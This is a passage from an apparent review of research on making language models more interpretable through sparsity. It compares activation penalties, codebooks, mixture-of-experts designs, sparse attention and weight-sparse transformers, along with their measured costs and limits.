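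Elhage and colleagues found signs that their models did this. One of the researchers sorted by hand about a thousand activations of a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially for parts of the body. After normalization, many more of the weak activations had nothing to do with left and right than before. The sorting was informal and not blind, but the effect was large. They concluded that SoLU makes some features easier to read and probably hides others, and that someone who looked only at SoLU's output could wrongly believe they had seen everything.

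Normalization also weakens the ratings. They were based on the passages where activations were largest before normalization. But normalization cancels the overall scale of SoLU's output, so part of what ranked a passage highly had no effect on the rest of the network. In a later note, the researchers say they have become more pessimistic about the measure. A neuron's strongest activations may have a single meaning while its weaker ones don't, particularly in a network designed to make strong activations clean.

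Performance fell when SoLU suppressed spread-out features and recovered when normalization allowed them again, as we'd expect if the network needs superposition. The researchers called this the first real evidence for superposition over rival explanations, though circumstantial. The normalization may also have helped by fixing the scale of the activations and making training easier, which is why they had originally added it.

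### Codes that are either on or off

*Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) replaced each activation vector with a sum of "codes", which are vectors from a learned list called a codebook. The network picks the k codes whose directions are most similar to the activation vector's and adds them up, each at full strength, so it can't represent features with small activations. With k = 8 and a list of 10,000 codes, the sum can carry at most 91 bits of information. Tamkin et al. inserted these codebooks into trained transformers and then continued training the whole network.

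In one test with planted variables, they generated sequences of two-digit numbers from a machine with 100 states, where each state could lead to ten others, and showed the network one digit at a time. Each feed-forward layer had 128 neurons, but there were 686 possible combinations of a state and the digit after it, so the combinations couldn't each have their own neuron. Still, individual codes picked out individual states. When one of these codes was active, its state was present 97.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.5% for the best neuron at the same level of recall.

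This network, which was trained to be sparse, recovered the variables that generated the data, but it was much worse at its task than the ordinary network. It used one code at a time in both its attention and feed-forward layers, and only 64% of the transitions it generated were valid, compared with 97% for the ordinary network. Networks with less restrictive codebooks did almost as well as the ordinary one.

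The match with the true states also got worse in the later layers, where several states often shared a code. These states tended to lead to similar predictions. Tamkin and colleagues suspect that the network switches at this point from identifying the current state to preparing its prediction. If so, the shared codes are variables the network uses, not errors, even though they differ from the variables that generated the data. Similar merging could have gone unnoticed in the Shakespeare models.

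On real text, codebooks raised the loss more when the bottleneck was narrower. A model with 410 million parameters had a loss of 2.41 on Wikipedia articles without codebooks, 2.55 with 64 codes per attention head, and 2.74 with eight. An ordinary model with 160 million parameters scored 2.72, so using eight codes per head raised the loss about as much as using a model with 60% fewer parameters.

The researchers also trained the codebooks while keeping the rest of the network frozen. The model predicted the next token correctly 31% of the time, compared with 46% when the whole network could adapt. They didn't tune every version thoroughly, but a gap this large suggests that the codes describe the adapted network much better than the original. They also note that the method interprets a new network rather than the one they started with.

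### L1 and TopK penalties compared

The essay *Training for Interpretability* compares several penalties on one small model, which makes their costs easier to compare. The model has six layers and about 30 million parameters, and it learned from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by language models. The penalties were:

- L1, on the total size of the neurons' activations.
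- TopK, which keeps only the most active 10% of neurons in each layer and sets the rest to zero.
- A decorrelation penalty, which discourages neurons from being active on the same inputs.
- An entropy penalty, which discourages each neuron from being active in many different kinds of context.

The essay measures capability by perplexity, which is the exponential of the cross-entropy loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. To measure polysemanticity, it sorts contexts into categories and computes how evenly each neuron's activations are spread over them. These are the results at the best or most informative strength of each penalty:

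| Penalty | Change in perplexity (from 19.8) | Change in polysemanticity |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | +3 | −5% |
| TopK, 10% of neurons | +0.7 | −30% |
| Decorrelation | +1.5 | +15% |
| Entropy | +0.5 | −20% |

The decorrelation penalty cut the correlation between neurons by about 40%, but the neurons became more polysemantic. Neurons can be uncorrelated and still polysemantic. For example, if two neurons encode two independent, equally variable features rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, yet the neurons are uncorrelated.

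TopK looks best, raising perplexity by about 3.5% (the essay's conclusion gives about 5%). Its reduction in polysemanticity is harder to judge, because about 35% of its neurons were never active on the test stories. If the average score counts those neurons as having no spread, it would fall by about a third even if the others hadn't changed. In a small check by hand, which also favored TopK, 9 of 20 randomly chosen neurons were clearly monosemantic, compared with 5 of 20 in the ordinary model. The entropy penalty's score is also less impressive than it looks, because the penalty trains the model on the same quantity used to grade it. Each setting had a single training run.

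SAEs fitted to the finished TopK model needed fewer active latents than those fitted to the ordinary model, but rebuilt the activations less accurately. The essay suggests that forcing activations to be sparse doesn't make the underlying features sparse. This may be right, but the result doesn't establish it, because an SAE can nearly always use fewer latents if it is allowed more error. We'd need to compare the errors at the same L0, as in the Shakespeare experiment.

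L1 may not usually harm performance as much as it did in this comparison. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) applies an L1 penalty to the feed-forward activations of larger models. At the strength it recommends, more than 30% of the neurons stayed inactive for a whole training step of about a million tokens, with no obvious effect on downstream tasks. In contrast, *Model Casting and Low-Parameter Gating* (2026) finds that adding L1 to the usual loss produced little sparsity and harmed performance more than combining the same penalty with a separate conversion phase after pretraining.

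Part of the disagreement may come from the activation function. With ReLU, a penalty can switch a neuron off completely. Smooth functions, such as the one *Model Casting and Low-Parameter Gating* uses in pretraining, are almost never exactly zero, so an L1 penalty mostly makes their activations smaller. TopK avoids this problem by setting activations to zero directly. *TopK Language Models* (2025) applies TopK to the hidden states that pass between layers and reports good performance even at high sparsity, but the model has to be moderately larger than an otherwise identical dense one.

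### A penalty that improves the model

A sparsity penalty can also make a model better at its task when there is plenty of data. *FactorEngram* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave a transformer an extra memory for common phrases. The last one, two and three tokens each serve as a key to a table, which returns a list of coefficients. These set how much of each vector in a shared dictionary is added to the model's activations. The model first multiplies each coefficient by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the context, so that "the bank" can add different content in a story about a river than in one about money. An L1 penalty on the coefficients encourages each phrase to use few dictionary vectors.

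The researchers trained a model with 340 million parameters, plus about a billion in the memory, on 30 billion tokens at four strengths of the penalty. The last column is the hardest of three tests in which the model has to find a fact hidden in a long text:

| λ | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Average accuracy on standard tasks | Finding a hidden fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.47 | 49.5% | 31.8% |
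| 0.0001 | 21.18 | 49.4% | 43.2% |
| 0.001 | 21.29 | 49.8% | 58.3% |
| 0.01 | 23.89 | 47.8% | 17.8% |

At moderate strengths the penalty slightly improves capability, and at the highest strength it raises perplexity by about 11%. Yang and colleagues also trained a billion-parameter model, but with only one penalty strength, so we don't know whether the benefit holds at that size.

The experiment doesn't show whether the penalty helps because phrases really are made of a few shared components, since the researchers never examined what the dictionary vectors stand for. The penalty might also help for a more mechanical reason. The dictionary vectors can have any length, so training can lower the penalty by making them longer and the coefficients smaller, which Cunningham and colleagues prevented in their SAEs by fixing the vectors' length. The model uses the same vectors to compute its context-dependent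 multipliers, and longer vectors would push those closer to 0 or 1. Sharper selection by context might improve the search for hidden facts whether or not the memory is sparse. To separate the two explanations, we could fix the length of the vectors here too and repeat the comparison.

### Changing only the dictionary

Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, also adds a penalty that is meant to produce cleaner units, but applies it to the SAE and leaves the language model frozen. The target is latents that blend several concepts. Earlier work had found a latent for Einstein whose direction was roughly a sum of directions for "scientist", "German" and "famous person". Levinson trains a second, much smaller SAE to rebuild the directions in the main SAE's dictionary from a few entries of its own. The main SAE then receives a penalty for each direction d that the small one rebuilds well:

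exp(−‖d − d̂‖²/σ²)

where d̂ is the rebuilt direction and σ² sets how quickly the penalty fades. It is 1 when the small SAE rebuilds the direction perfectly, 0.37 when the squared error equals σ², and close to zero when the error is large. The two SAEs take turns training, so the main one keeps moving its directions away from whatever the small one has learned.

On GPT-2 large, the best of nine settings lowered the average correlation between latents' activity by 7.5%. In one case, the new SAE had separate latents for "too hot" and "me too", where an ordinary SAE had a single latent for "too". A language model also tested how well short descriptions of the latents matched their behaviour, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 is chance. The average score rose from 0.230 to 0.248, but only 51.6% of the latents scored higher than their counterparts in the ordinary SAE. Korznikov and colleagues also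 showed, using random baselines, that a score of this kind is little evidence of whether the dictionary's directions are right.

Because the language model is frozen, only the SAE's description of it becomes less accurate. The SAE's reconstruction error rose by 9.3%, and inserting its reconstructions into the model raised the loss by 3.1%, compared with 2.5% for the ordinary SAE.

With a stronger penalty, the reconstruction error rose by 13 to 20%, and the latents became more correlated instead of less. Levinson thinks the stronger penalty was forcing apart directions that belong together because their concepts are related, and accepts that a single latent for Einstein may be a good use of a dictionary entry. We can tell that the penalty went too far because the model was frozen, so its activations stayed the same while the dictionary fit them less well. If the model had been trained under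 the same penalty, its activations could have changed to fit the dictionary, and the problem might never have shown up in the reconstruction error.

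## Architectures with many units of which few are active

Besides adding a penalty that makes an existing layer's activity sparser, researchers can also build a layer with far more neurons than usual and a rule that lets only a few be active for each token. Every neuron in a feed-forward layer adds its own fixed vector to the output, multiplied by the neuron's activation. If eight neurons are active, the output is exactly a sum of eight scaled vectors from a large fixed set. An SAE describes a dense layer's activations in the same form, but only approximately. In the wide layer, the neurons serve as the dictionary entries, so there is no reconstruction error.

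In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a simple version, a five-layer language model trained on TinyStories. Each feed-forward layer has 8,192 neurons and keeps only the eight largest activations. A dense model with 1,024 neurons per layer reached the same loss. They compared the two models with the kind of test used for SAE latents, in which a language model predicts a unit's activity from a short description. The predictions were 87% accurate for the sparse model and 61% for the dense one, where guessing gives 50%. A dense model with 8,192 neurons per layer scored 67%, so most of the gain came from sparsity rather than width.

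This network's dictionary is known and the assumption behind SAEs holds exactly, so we can check whether an SAE finds that dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues fitted an SAE with the right number of latents and the right L0 to one layer's output, and it mostly returned a different dictionary. On average, a neuron's output vector had a cosine similarity of 0.47 with the nearest entry in the SAE's dictionary, compared with roughly 0.24 for random directions. A transcoder, which works from the layer's input, reached 0.71.

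The sparse model's main drawback is that it has to compute all 8,192 activations to find the eight largest. Its feed-forward layers therefore need about four times as much computation as those of the dense model with the same loss, even if they skip the output step for inactive neurons. A mixture-of-experts layer reduces this computation by choosing which neurons to use before computing their activations.

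### How a mixture-of-experts layer selects its neurons

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer divides its neurons into groups called experts, each of which is a small feed-forward network. For each token, a component called the router selects a few experts:

1. The router multiplies the token's activation vector x by a learned matrix, which gives one score per expert.
2. It keeps the k highest scores.
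3. Softmax turns those scores into weights.
4. The selected experts process x, and the others do nothing.
5. The layer multiplies each selected expert's output by its weight and adds up the results.

With four experts, scores of (2, 1, 0, −1) and k = 2, the output is 0.73f₁(x) + 0.27f₂(x). The training loss usually includes a term that encourages balanced use of the experts, because otherwise the router may send nearly all inputs to a few of them.

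Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* that a mixture-of-experts layer is equivalent to one wide, sparse layer. The wide layer contains the neurons of all the experts. Each neuron's activation is multiplied by the weight the router gives its expert, which is zero for experts that the router didn't select. Eight experts with 2,048 neurons each make a layer of 16,384 neurons, of which at most 4,096 are active when the router selects two experts.

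### Two designs for readable units

Within a selected expert, nearly all the neurons are usually active. Yang and colleagues' MoE-X uses ReLU in the experts, which cut the average number of active neurons from about 4,091 to 166 in their chess model. Its router also gives the highest scores to the experts likely to have the fewest active neurons. Counting them would require running every expert, so the router estimates the number by treating each expert's weights as random draws from Gaussian distributions. For a given token, the inputs to the expert's neurons then have some mean μ and standard deviation σ. The expected share of active neurons, those with inputs above zero, is Φ(μ/σ), where Φ(a) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below a. If μ is two standard deviations below zero, the expected share is about 2%.

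The researchers trained on records of chess games because the board has known properties to look for in the network. For each property, they found the neuron that detects it best, then averaged these neurons' F1 scores to get a coverage score. A reconstruction score measures how well the neurons together recover the board. The dense baseline had 4,096 neurons per layer, the same number as two selected experts combined.

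| Model | Loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, smooth activation function | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense, ReLU | 0.215 | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| Ordinary MoE | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

Ordinary routing accounts for almost all the gain in coverage. ReLU experts account for most of the further gain in reconstruction, since they scored 0.829 even with an ordinary router. But ReLU lowered both scores in the dense model, and SoLU also scored below the dense baseline, so sparser activity doesn't reliably make neurons more readable.

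The models in the table use equal numbers of parameters per token, but MoE-X started from the weights of a dense model, so its total training compute may have been higher. In the language experiments, even the parameters per token differed. The small MoE-X used 180 million and reached a perplexity of 19.4 on web text, while the dense GPT-2 used 124 million and reached 22.8. Automatic descriptions fitted MoE-X's neurons about as well as the latents of an SAE on GPT-2.

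In an ordinary mixture of experts (MoE), the selected experts all add to the same output coordinates, so their contributions mix even if each expert has a clear speciality. *Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) proposes a layer, MoWE, in which each of 768 experts reads the whole input but writes only to its own output coordinate. The router selects 38 experts per token, and the layer adds nothing to the other 730 coordinates.

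The comparison used two 19-layer MoWE models and two 19-layer dense baselines, all trained on 10 billion tokens with almost exactly the same amount of computation per token. The average loss was 2.417 for MoWE and 2.452 for the dense models. In an earlier pilot with ten layers and half as much data, the dense model's loss was 0.07 lower than MoWE's.

To measure readability, a language model described each coordinate from 20 passages on which it was highly active, then rated how well the description fitted 20 others. Since a vague description fits almost anything, the researchers also rated a description of a different coordinate on the same passages. If r is the rating of the right description and q the rating of the wrong one, both between 0 and 1, then

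specificity = (r − q)/(1 − q)

| Units | r | q | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense coordinates | 0.573 | 0.317 | 0.375 |
| Ordinary MoE coordinates | 0.630 | 0.495 | 0.268 |
| MoWE coordinates | 0.601 | 0.162 | 0.523 |
| MoWE coordinates, randomly rotated | 0.633 | 0.403 | 0.384 |
| Latents of an SAE on the dense model | 0.570 | 0.159 | 0.489 |

The right descriptions fit about equally well in every row. MoWE scores higher because its coordinates differ more from one another, as we'd expect when a router sends different tokens to different coordinates. Rotation removes most of this advantage, so the advantage depends on MoWE's particular coordinates. In the ordinary MoE, rotation makes little difference, which suggests that routing alone doesn't make the output coordinates readable.

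### Does readability cost capability?

Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, shrinks each expert to a single neuron and removes its activation function. For an input z, the layer computes

output = Σ gᵢ (aᵢ · z) bᵢ

where aᵢ is what neuron i reads, bᵢ is what it writes, and gᵢ is its gate. Only eight gates are nonzero (the full layer adds up several such sums). Scoring a million neurons one by one would be expensive, so the gating network computes two lists of a thousand scores and identifies each neuron by a pair of entries, one from each list. Once the gates are fixed, the layer is linear, which makes it much easier to analyse. Surprisingly, this also helped performance. Putting ReLU back raised perplexity from 18.2 to 21.1.

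Schug compared these layers with two kinds of dense layer and two kinds of MoE layer at four training budgets, choosing the best model size for each. The sparsely gated linear neurons gave lower perplexity than dense layers at equal compute. This is good evidence against the claim that very sparse activity must make a model worse. (Forcing most weights to zero is different, and costs far more compute.)

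This comparison doesn't refute the claim that interpretability involves a trade-off, because Schug didn't measure how interpretable the models were. Schug studied interpretability in a separate four-layer model trained on TinyStories, with no dense model for comparison. That study examined which tokens have similar sets of gates and found, for example, that the closest matches for "dog" included other animals. This shows that combinations of neurons carry meaning, but the individual neurons could still be polysemantic.

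The choice of baseline also matters, because MoE models usually beat dense models at a given compute budget. MoWE's perplexity was about 3% lower than the dense models', but 22% higher than that of Mankash and colleagues' ordinary MoE, which had a loss of 2.22. The ordinary MoE used 3% more computation and a third more parameters, which may explain part of the gap. But writing to separate coordinates probably also hurts performance, an effect that the benefits of routing hide in the comparison with dense models. On web text, MoE-X had a higher perplexity than an ordinary MoE in its small version and a lower one in its medium version. Schug's layers are the best evidence that the harm to performance can be small, because they were also competitive with both kinds of MoE.

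Networks that use equal compute can also need different amounts of memory. In Schug's largest models, less than 0.1% of the feed-forward parameters are active for each token, but the computer must still store all of them. Schug notes that the same number of operations may take different amounts of time on current hardware, which suits dense computation better.

### Less polysemantic neurons without training for them

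Developers use MoE layers to save compute, but the neurons in these layers may also be easier to interpret. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) compared 12 MoE and dense language models on 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of computer code. For each concept, the researchers trained classifiers on between 1 and 64 neurons and kept the best result from any layer or expert. In the MoE models, a single neuron was often nearly enough to identify a concept, while dense models usually needed several. OLMoE, which uses one billion parameters per token, did better than a dense model from the same family that uses seven billion. Among the MoE models, those that select a smaller share of their experts did better.

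This doesn't contradict the low specificity of the ordinary MoE's output coordinates, because Herbst and colleagues examined the neurons inside each expert, before the experts' outputs mix.

The router may explain much of the result, though, because each expert's classifiers used only tokens that the router had sent to that expert. Suppose a neuron would respond to both LaTeX brackets and French verbs, but its expert receives only LaTeX. The neuron looks monosemantic, and in a sense it is, since it never processes French, but the router separates the LaTeX from the French. Filtering can also unbalance the test. If 90% of an expert's tokens contain the concept, a classifier that labels every token positive has an F1 score of about 0.95. The researchers acknowledge that the router acts as a first filter.

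*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) studied the cause in toy models like those of Elhage and colleagues. In one comparison, a dense model compressed 20 features into six dimensions, and an MoE did so with three experts of two dimensions each. Any two features can interfere in the dense model, but in the MoE only features in the same expert can. As the number of experts increased and the total number of parameters stayed the same, the MoE models represented fewer features per dimension, approaching one. Like superposition, routing takes advantage of features that seldom occur together, but it uses different dimensions for different inputs, which leaves less to gain from superposition.

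The dense toy models still had lower loss at every level of feature sparsity, although the gap shrank as the number of experts grew. Unlike the MoE models, the dense models used all their parameters on every input. When the router was initialized to assign a group of features to each expert, the expert cleanly represented only the most important features in its group. A different initial assignment led to clean representations of different features, so a clean unit can partly reflect how training began.

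### Removing attention connections after training

Routing makes feed-forward layers sparse, but a model can also have too many connections between tokens to trace. An attention head compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each earlier token, and copies more information from the tokens that match best. Each query-key pair is an edge. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) starts with a trained model and adds a gate to every edge. Each gate opens with probability σ(q · k) and otherwise blocks its edge completely. Here q is the query, k is the key and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1.

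Further training minimizes the expected number of open edges, subject to the condition that the prediction loss stays at or below a target τ:

expected open edges + λ(loss − τ)

λ rises when the loss is above the target, so training concentrates on prediction, and falls when the loss is below it, so training closes more gates. Another term keeps the model's predictions close to the original's. The target loss was 3.50 for GPT-2, which started at 3.48, and 2.29 for OLMo-7B, which started at 2.25. These targets allow perplexity to rise by about 2% and 4%. Only 0.22% of GPT-2's edges and 0.44% of OLMo's remained active.

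The researchers then replaced activations to find the smallest circuit that accounts for 90% of a model's preference for the right answer. Across several tasks, the circuits in the original models had 1.4 to 4.5 times as many heads as those in the sparse models, and 5.4 to 97 times as many edges. For copying a sequence of letters, the circuit had 61 heads in the original GPT-2 and 9 in the sparse version.

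They also fitted cross-layer transcoders to both versions of GPT-2 and traced how latents affect one another through attention. The original needed 16.1 times as many query-key pairs and 3.4 times as many heads as the sparse model to account for 90% of the average link between latents. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model carried 80% of the effect of latents about "large" on the prediction "small", compared with more than 40 in the original. Cross-layer transcoders can skip steps that the network takes, so a small graph isn't necessarily correct.

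Draye and colleagues infer that much of a transformer's attention computation is redundant. Their results show that a slightly changed model can work without most of its edges, but the original may still use them. The two versions can make similar predictions through different computations, as the two coin networks did. Restricting the original to the edges that survive in the sparse model, without further training, would show whether it relies on the same connections.

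### Rating units and changing them

Mankash and colleagues also tested whether routing can recover the factors that generated the data. Each example had one of 32 hidden causes, which produced both the input and the target output. Dense, MoE and MoWE models performed equally well, and both routers learned to sort examples by cause. Each MoWE coordinate was associated with fewer causes than coordinates in the other models. However, the task suits a router unusually well because each example has exactly one cause, whereas a real sentence can be French, legal and sarcastic at once.

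When several units are active together, what they represent may depend on the combination. A reader of *Interpretable by Construction*, a post about a similar architecture, gives the example of two units that represent "dog" and "cat" when active alone but "bird" when active together. Training for prediction can favour such codes because they convey more information with the same number of active units. Labelling the two units separately would miss part of what the network represents.

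Ratings can't rule this out, and some of the studies offer little else. Yang and colleagues didn't change MoE-X's units to see what happened. Herbst and colleagues labelled whole experts, many of which seemed to do narrow tasks such as closing LaTeX brackets, and found that these experts usually contributed to the words their labels predicted. But they calculated the contributions without removing any experts. They also counted an expert as a high contributor if it ranked in the top eight of its layer, which requires little more than being selected, since OLMoE selects eight of its 64 experts for each token.

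Other studies did intervene. Schug replaced the gates for one noun with those for another in prompts such as "The turtle was", and found moderate effects on the predicted adjective. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports that steering and suppressing single-neuron experts changed the output in line with the experts' labels. When the same token appeared in different contexts, 86% of the experts it used were different, so the router did not choose experts by token identity alone.

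Korznikov and colleagues zeroed all the neurons outside a proposed circuit. In 14 of 15 prompts beyond their main example, keeping at most 50 neurons was enough to retain 95% of the predicted word's probability, and the median was 12 neurons. In the main example, removing the 11-neuron circuit still left about a fifth of the original probability, so the network had other ways to reach the answer.

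Mankash and colleagues traced four coordinates that help MoWE complete "A right angle is 90" with "degrees". Zeroing all four lowered the score for "degrees" far more than zeroing random active coordinates did, but its probability fell only from 0.715 to 0.670. They also stored seven values from one partial refusal and added them to the model's activations on 100 hazardous requests. In every case, the most likely next word became one that could begin a refusal. Seven values from the dense model had no such effect. MoWE is therefore easier to steer through a few coordinates, but a dense model may represent refusal just as clearly in a direction that involves hundreds of coordinates.

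Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, ran a stricter test on Command A+, a language model with 218 billion parameters. From the router's choices, they identified six groups of 16 experts that seemed to specialise in Arabic, Chinese, Spanish, mathematics, code and general knowledge. Before removing any experts, they fixed the groups and two criteria: removing a group had to harm performance in its own area more than removing 16 random experts did, and at least three times as much as it harmed performance in any other area.

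Only the Arabic group clearly passed. Removing it raised the loss on Arabic text by 1.80, compared with at most 0.43 on any other language. The Spanish group passed on one collection of texts, but on another, removing it damaged Arabic too much. Removing the mathematics group also hurt general reasoning when the researchers scored the model's answers, though not when they measured the likelihood of the correct solutions. The router's choices had shown which experts process Spanish or mathematics, but not whether those experts do anything else. Herbst and colleagues' finding that experts do narrow tasks may explain why such broad groups failed, but their narrower labels haven't yet been tested this way.

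## Experiments that force most weights to zero

In a mixture-of-experts layer, few neurons are active for each token, but each of them still reads from and writes to nearly every entry of the activation vector, so tracing one neuron's effects can mean following thousands of connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) removed most of these connections by training small transformers at OpenAI in which as few as 1 in 1,000 weights were nonzero. They then looked for the parts that perform simple tasks.

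One reason to constrain weights is that superposition connects unrelated features, because a neuron that reads one feature also picks up others that overlap with it. A dense network contains many of these interference weights, which make its computations harder to trace. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* describes weight sparsity as a straightforward way to rule them out. But this works only if the network's neurons and channels are themselves the features. If one neuron carries two features, each of its few connections still carries both.

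### The training step

The models have nearly the same architecture as GPT-2. They learned from Python code written by earlier OpenAI models, including 10 billion tokens of especially simple and repetitive code. Each training step has two parts:

1. An ordinary optimizer updates every weight, including those currently at zero.
2. In each matrix, the procedure keeps the weights with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero.

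The fraction of weights kept is the same for every matrix. It starts at 100% and falls steadily to its target over the first half of training, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. A removed weight can return, but it starts from zero at each step, so a single update has to make it larger than the smallest surviving weight. Gao and colleagues suspect that the method doesn't explore the possible sets of connections efficiently.

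The models' activations are sparse too, and in most parts of the network only a quarter of them can be nonzero. Adding some activation sparsity to the weight sparsity helped, but too much worsened the trade-off between capability and interpretability. One component, a table that adjusts the prediction using only the current token, stays dense. With this table, the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs of tokens.

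### Finding the smallest circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two next tokens. In one, a string opens with a single or double quotation mark, and the model must close it with the matching one. In another, a variable is either a set or a string, and the model must choose the operation that suits its type. Others involve counting brackets or telling a "for" loop from a "while" loop.

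They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each task. A circuit consists of nodes and edges. A node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads or writes one entry of the residual stream, the list of numbers that all layers share. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. A neuron that reads from one entry and writes to another is a circuit with three nodes and two edges.

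The pruning method gives each node i a number τᵢ. If τᵢ is positive, the node works normally. Otherwise its activation stays at its average over the training text. The network's weights stay fixed while the method adjusts these numbers to minimise

task loss + c · (number of nodes kept)

where c sets the price of a node. Like L0, this on-off switch has no useful slope, so the method borrows the slope of a smooth curve when it updates τᵢ. The same nodes stay on for every prompt and every token. A final search finds how many nodes the circuit needs to reach a target loss, usually 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

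Small circuits are hard to find. Gao and colleagues ran the pruning up to 256 times for each combination of model and task, with different settings. Their method found much smaller circuits than keeping the nodes with the highest estimated effect on the loss. After pruning, they rescaled and shifted each circuit's output scores because the circuits were often badly calibrated, but they say it's unclear whether this is principled.

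### The circuit that closes a string

The circuit for matching quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to follow from start to finish.

In the first feed-forward layer, two neurons respond to the opening quotation mark. One, a quote detector, writes a positive value for both single and double marks. The other, a quote classifier, writes a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one. A later attention head uses the detector's value as its key, so the last token attends to the opening mark. The head then copies the classifier's value to the last token, where it favours a mark of the same kind.

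Suppose the opening mark has an attention score of 5 and each of ten other tokens has a score of 0. Softmax gives the opening mark a share of about 0.94. If the classifier's value is 1 for a double mark, −1 for a single mark and 0 elsewhere, the head outputs 0.94 or −0.94, and the sign determines the answer.

The head's query looked constant. Gao and colleagues checked this by fixing it at one value on all the training text. The loss rose by 0.000026, compared with 0.000147 when they removed the query. A constant therefore describes the query well, but it misses nearly a fifth of what the query contributes outside this task.

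The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of the circuit have 41 edges between them, and the task uses 9 of them. The other 32 can matter only for other text. Gao and colleagues think someone could still have found this circuit without knowing the task. They are less hopeful about the other two circuits they studied by hand. One counts nested brackets by averaging a bracket detector's output over the preceding text. This account let them predict inputs that would fool the model. The circuit's six main channels have 283 edges, and the parts left out of the description have another 1,217. The other circuit tracks a variable's type through two attention heads, whose relevant channels have 100 edges.

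Each of these three explanations took a researcher about a day of work, including removing leftover nodes by hand. The researchers chose the circuits because they looked simple, so the typical circuit is probably harder to understand.

### Circuits sixteen times smaller

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that had about the same loss on the training text. Averaged over the tasks, the sparse model's circuits had about one sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's at any given task loss.

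Ablation tests showed that the circuits were sufficient, since they preserved performance when everything else was held at its average, and necessary, since ablating them severely damaged performance. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) replicated the main results but argues that the pruned circuits may not match what the models really compute.

The factor of 16 also depends on counting edges, even though the pruning removes only whole nodes. If ten neurons each read from the same ten channels, a dense model has 100 edges between them, even if 90 have almost no effect. A sparse model with the same 20 nodes might have only ten edges. Some of the difference could therefore come from negligible edges that the pruning could not remove from the dense circuits. Gao and colleagues agree that pruning edges directly would be better. Missing edges still make a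 circuit easier to read, because nobody has to check whether they matter.

### Width and the trade-off

Setting more weights to zero in a model of fixed size makes its circuits smaller and its predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same makes its circuits smaller and its predictions better. For example, a matrix with 1,000 rows, 1,000 columns and 20,000 nonzero weights has an average of 20 nonzero weights per row. Doubling both dimensions gives four times as many places to put the same 20,000 weights and lowers the average to 10 per row. The wider network can do everything the narrower one could, since the extra rows and columns can be left empty. It can also use separate neurons for features that previously had to share one.

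Some sharing remains even in wide networks. Some nodes had the same meaning throughout the training text, but others didn't, and in the more complex tasks a concept was often spread over several nodes that also did other things. This happened much less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues offer two possible explanations. A little superposition across small groups of nodes may be useful however wide the network is, or the networks may still be too narrow, since their layers have thousands of channels while large SAEs have millions of latents. Only the second explanation implies that the remaining polysemantic nodes will disappear in a wide enough network.

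Circuit size is only one measure of how easy a network is to understand. A node is also simpler to explain if it is either on or off than if its exact strength matters. Gao and colleagues forced each node in a circuit to take one of two values and measured how much the task loss rose. The results were noisy, but at a fixed total size, the loss generally rose less in models with more nonzero weights. Although the sparsest models had the smallest circuits, their nodes were harder to reduce to two values. Some nodes had sensible intermediate values, such as one in the bracket circuit that took three, for text outside a list, inside a list, and inside a nested list.

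### What it costs

The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of equal capability. This overhead is far larger than that of the sparsely active networks in the last section.

Much of the problem comes from hardware, because graphics processors do most of their arithmetic in units that multiply solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100 chip, these units perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Nonzero weights scattered through a matrix don't form solid blocks, so the chip must either multiply mostly zeros or use its slower units. Gao and colleagues argue that even specially designed chips couldn't eliminate the speed difference, because routing each weight separately takes up space on the chip. They conclude that such models will probably never match the capabilities of the leading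 dense ones.

Some of the extra compute may be avoidable. Many neurons become inactive during training, and better optimisation might put them back to use. Training for longer wasn't a solution, because it generally made the circuits larger even as it lowered the loss. The researchers also struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A year later, Barez and colleagues still described both this limit and the extra compute as unsolved.

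### Testing single weights

To find each of these circuits, a researcher first had to choose a task. A weight with a clear role in closing strings might do something unrelated in other text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether a short description could predict, across all kinds of training text, when a single weight matters.

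They set one weight to zero, found the places where the model's predictions changed most, and gave these to a language model. It wrote 100 candidate rules as short Python functions that look at nearby tokens, for example "the current token is 'import' or 'from'". To score a rule, they switched the weight off everywhere and then restored it only where the rule was true. They also did the reverse, restoring the weight only where the rule was false. Let L₀ be the original loss, L₁ the loss with the weight off everywhere, and L(rule) and L(not rule) the losses after each partial restoration. Then

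recovery = 1 − (L(rule) − L₀)/(L₁ − L₀)

inverse = 1 − (L(not rule) − L₀)/(L₁ − L₀)

score = the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse

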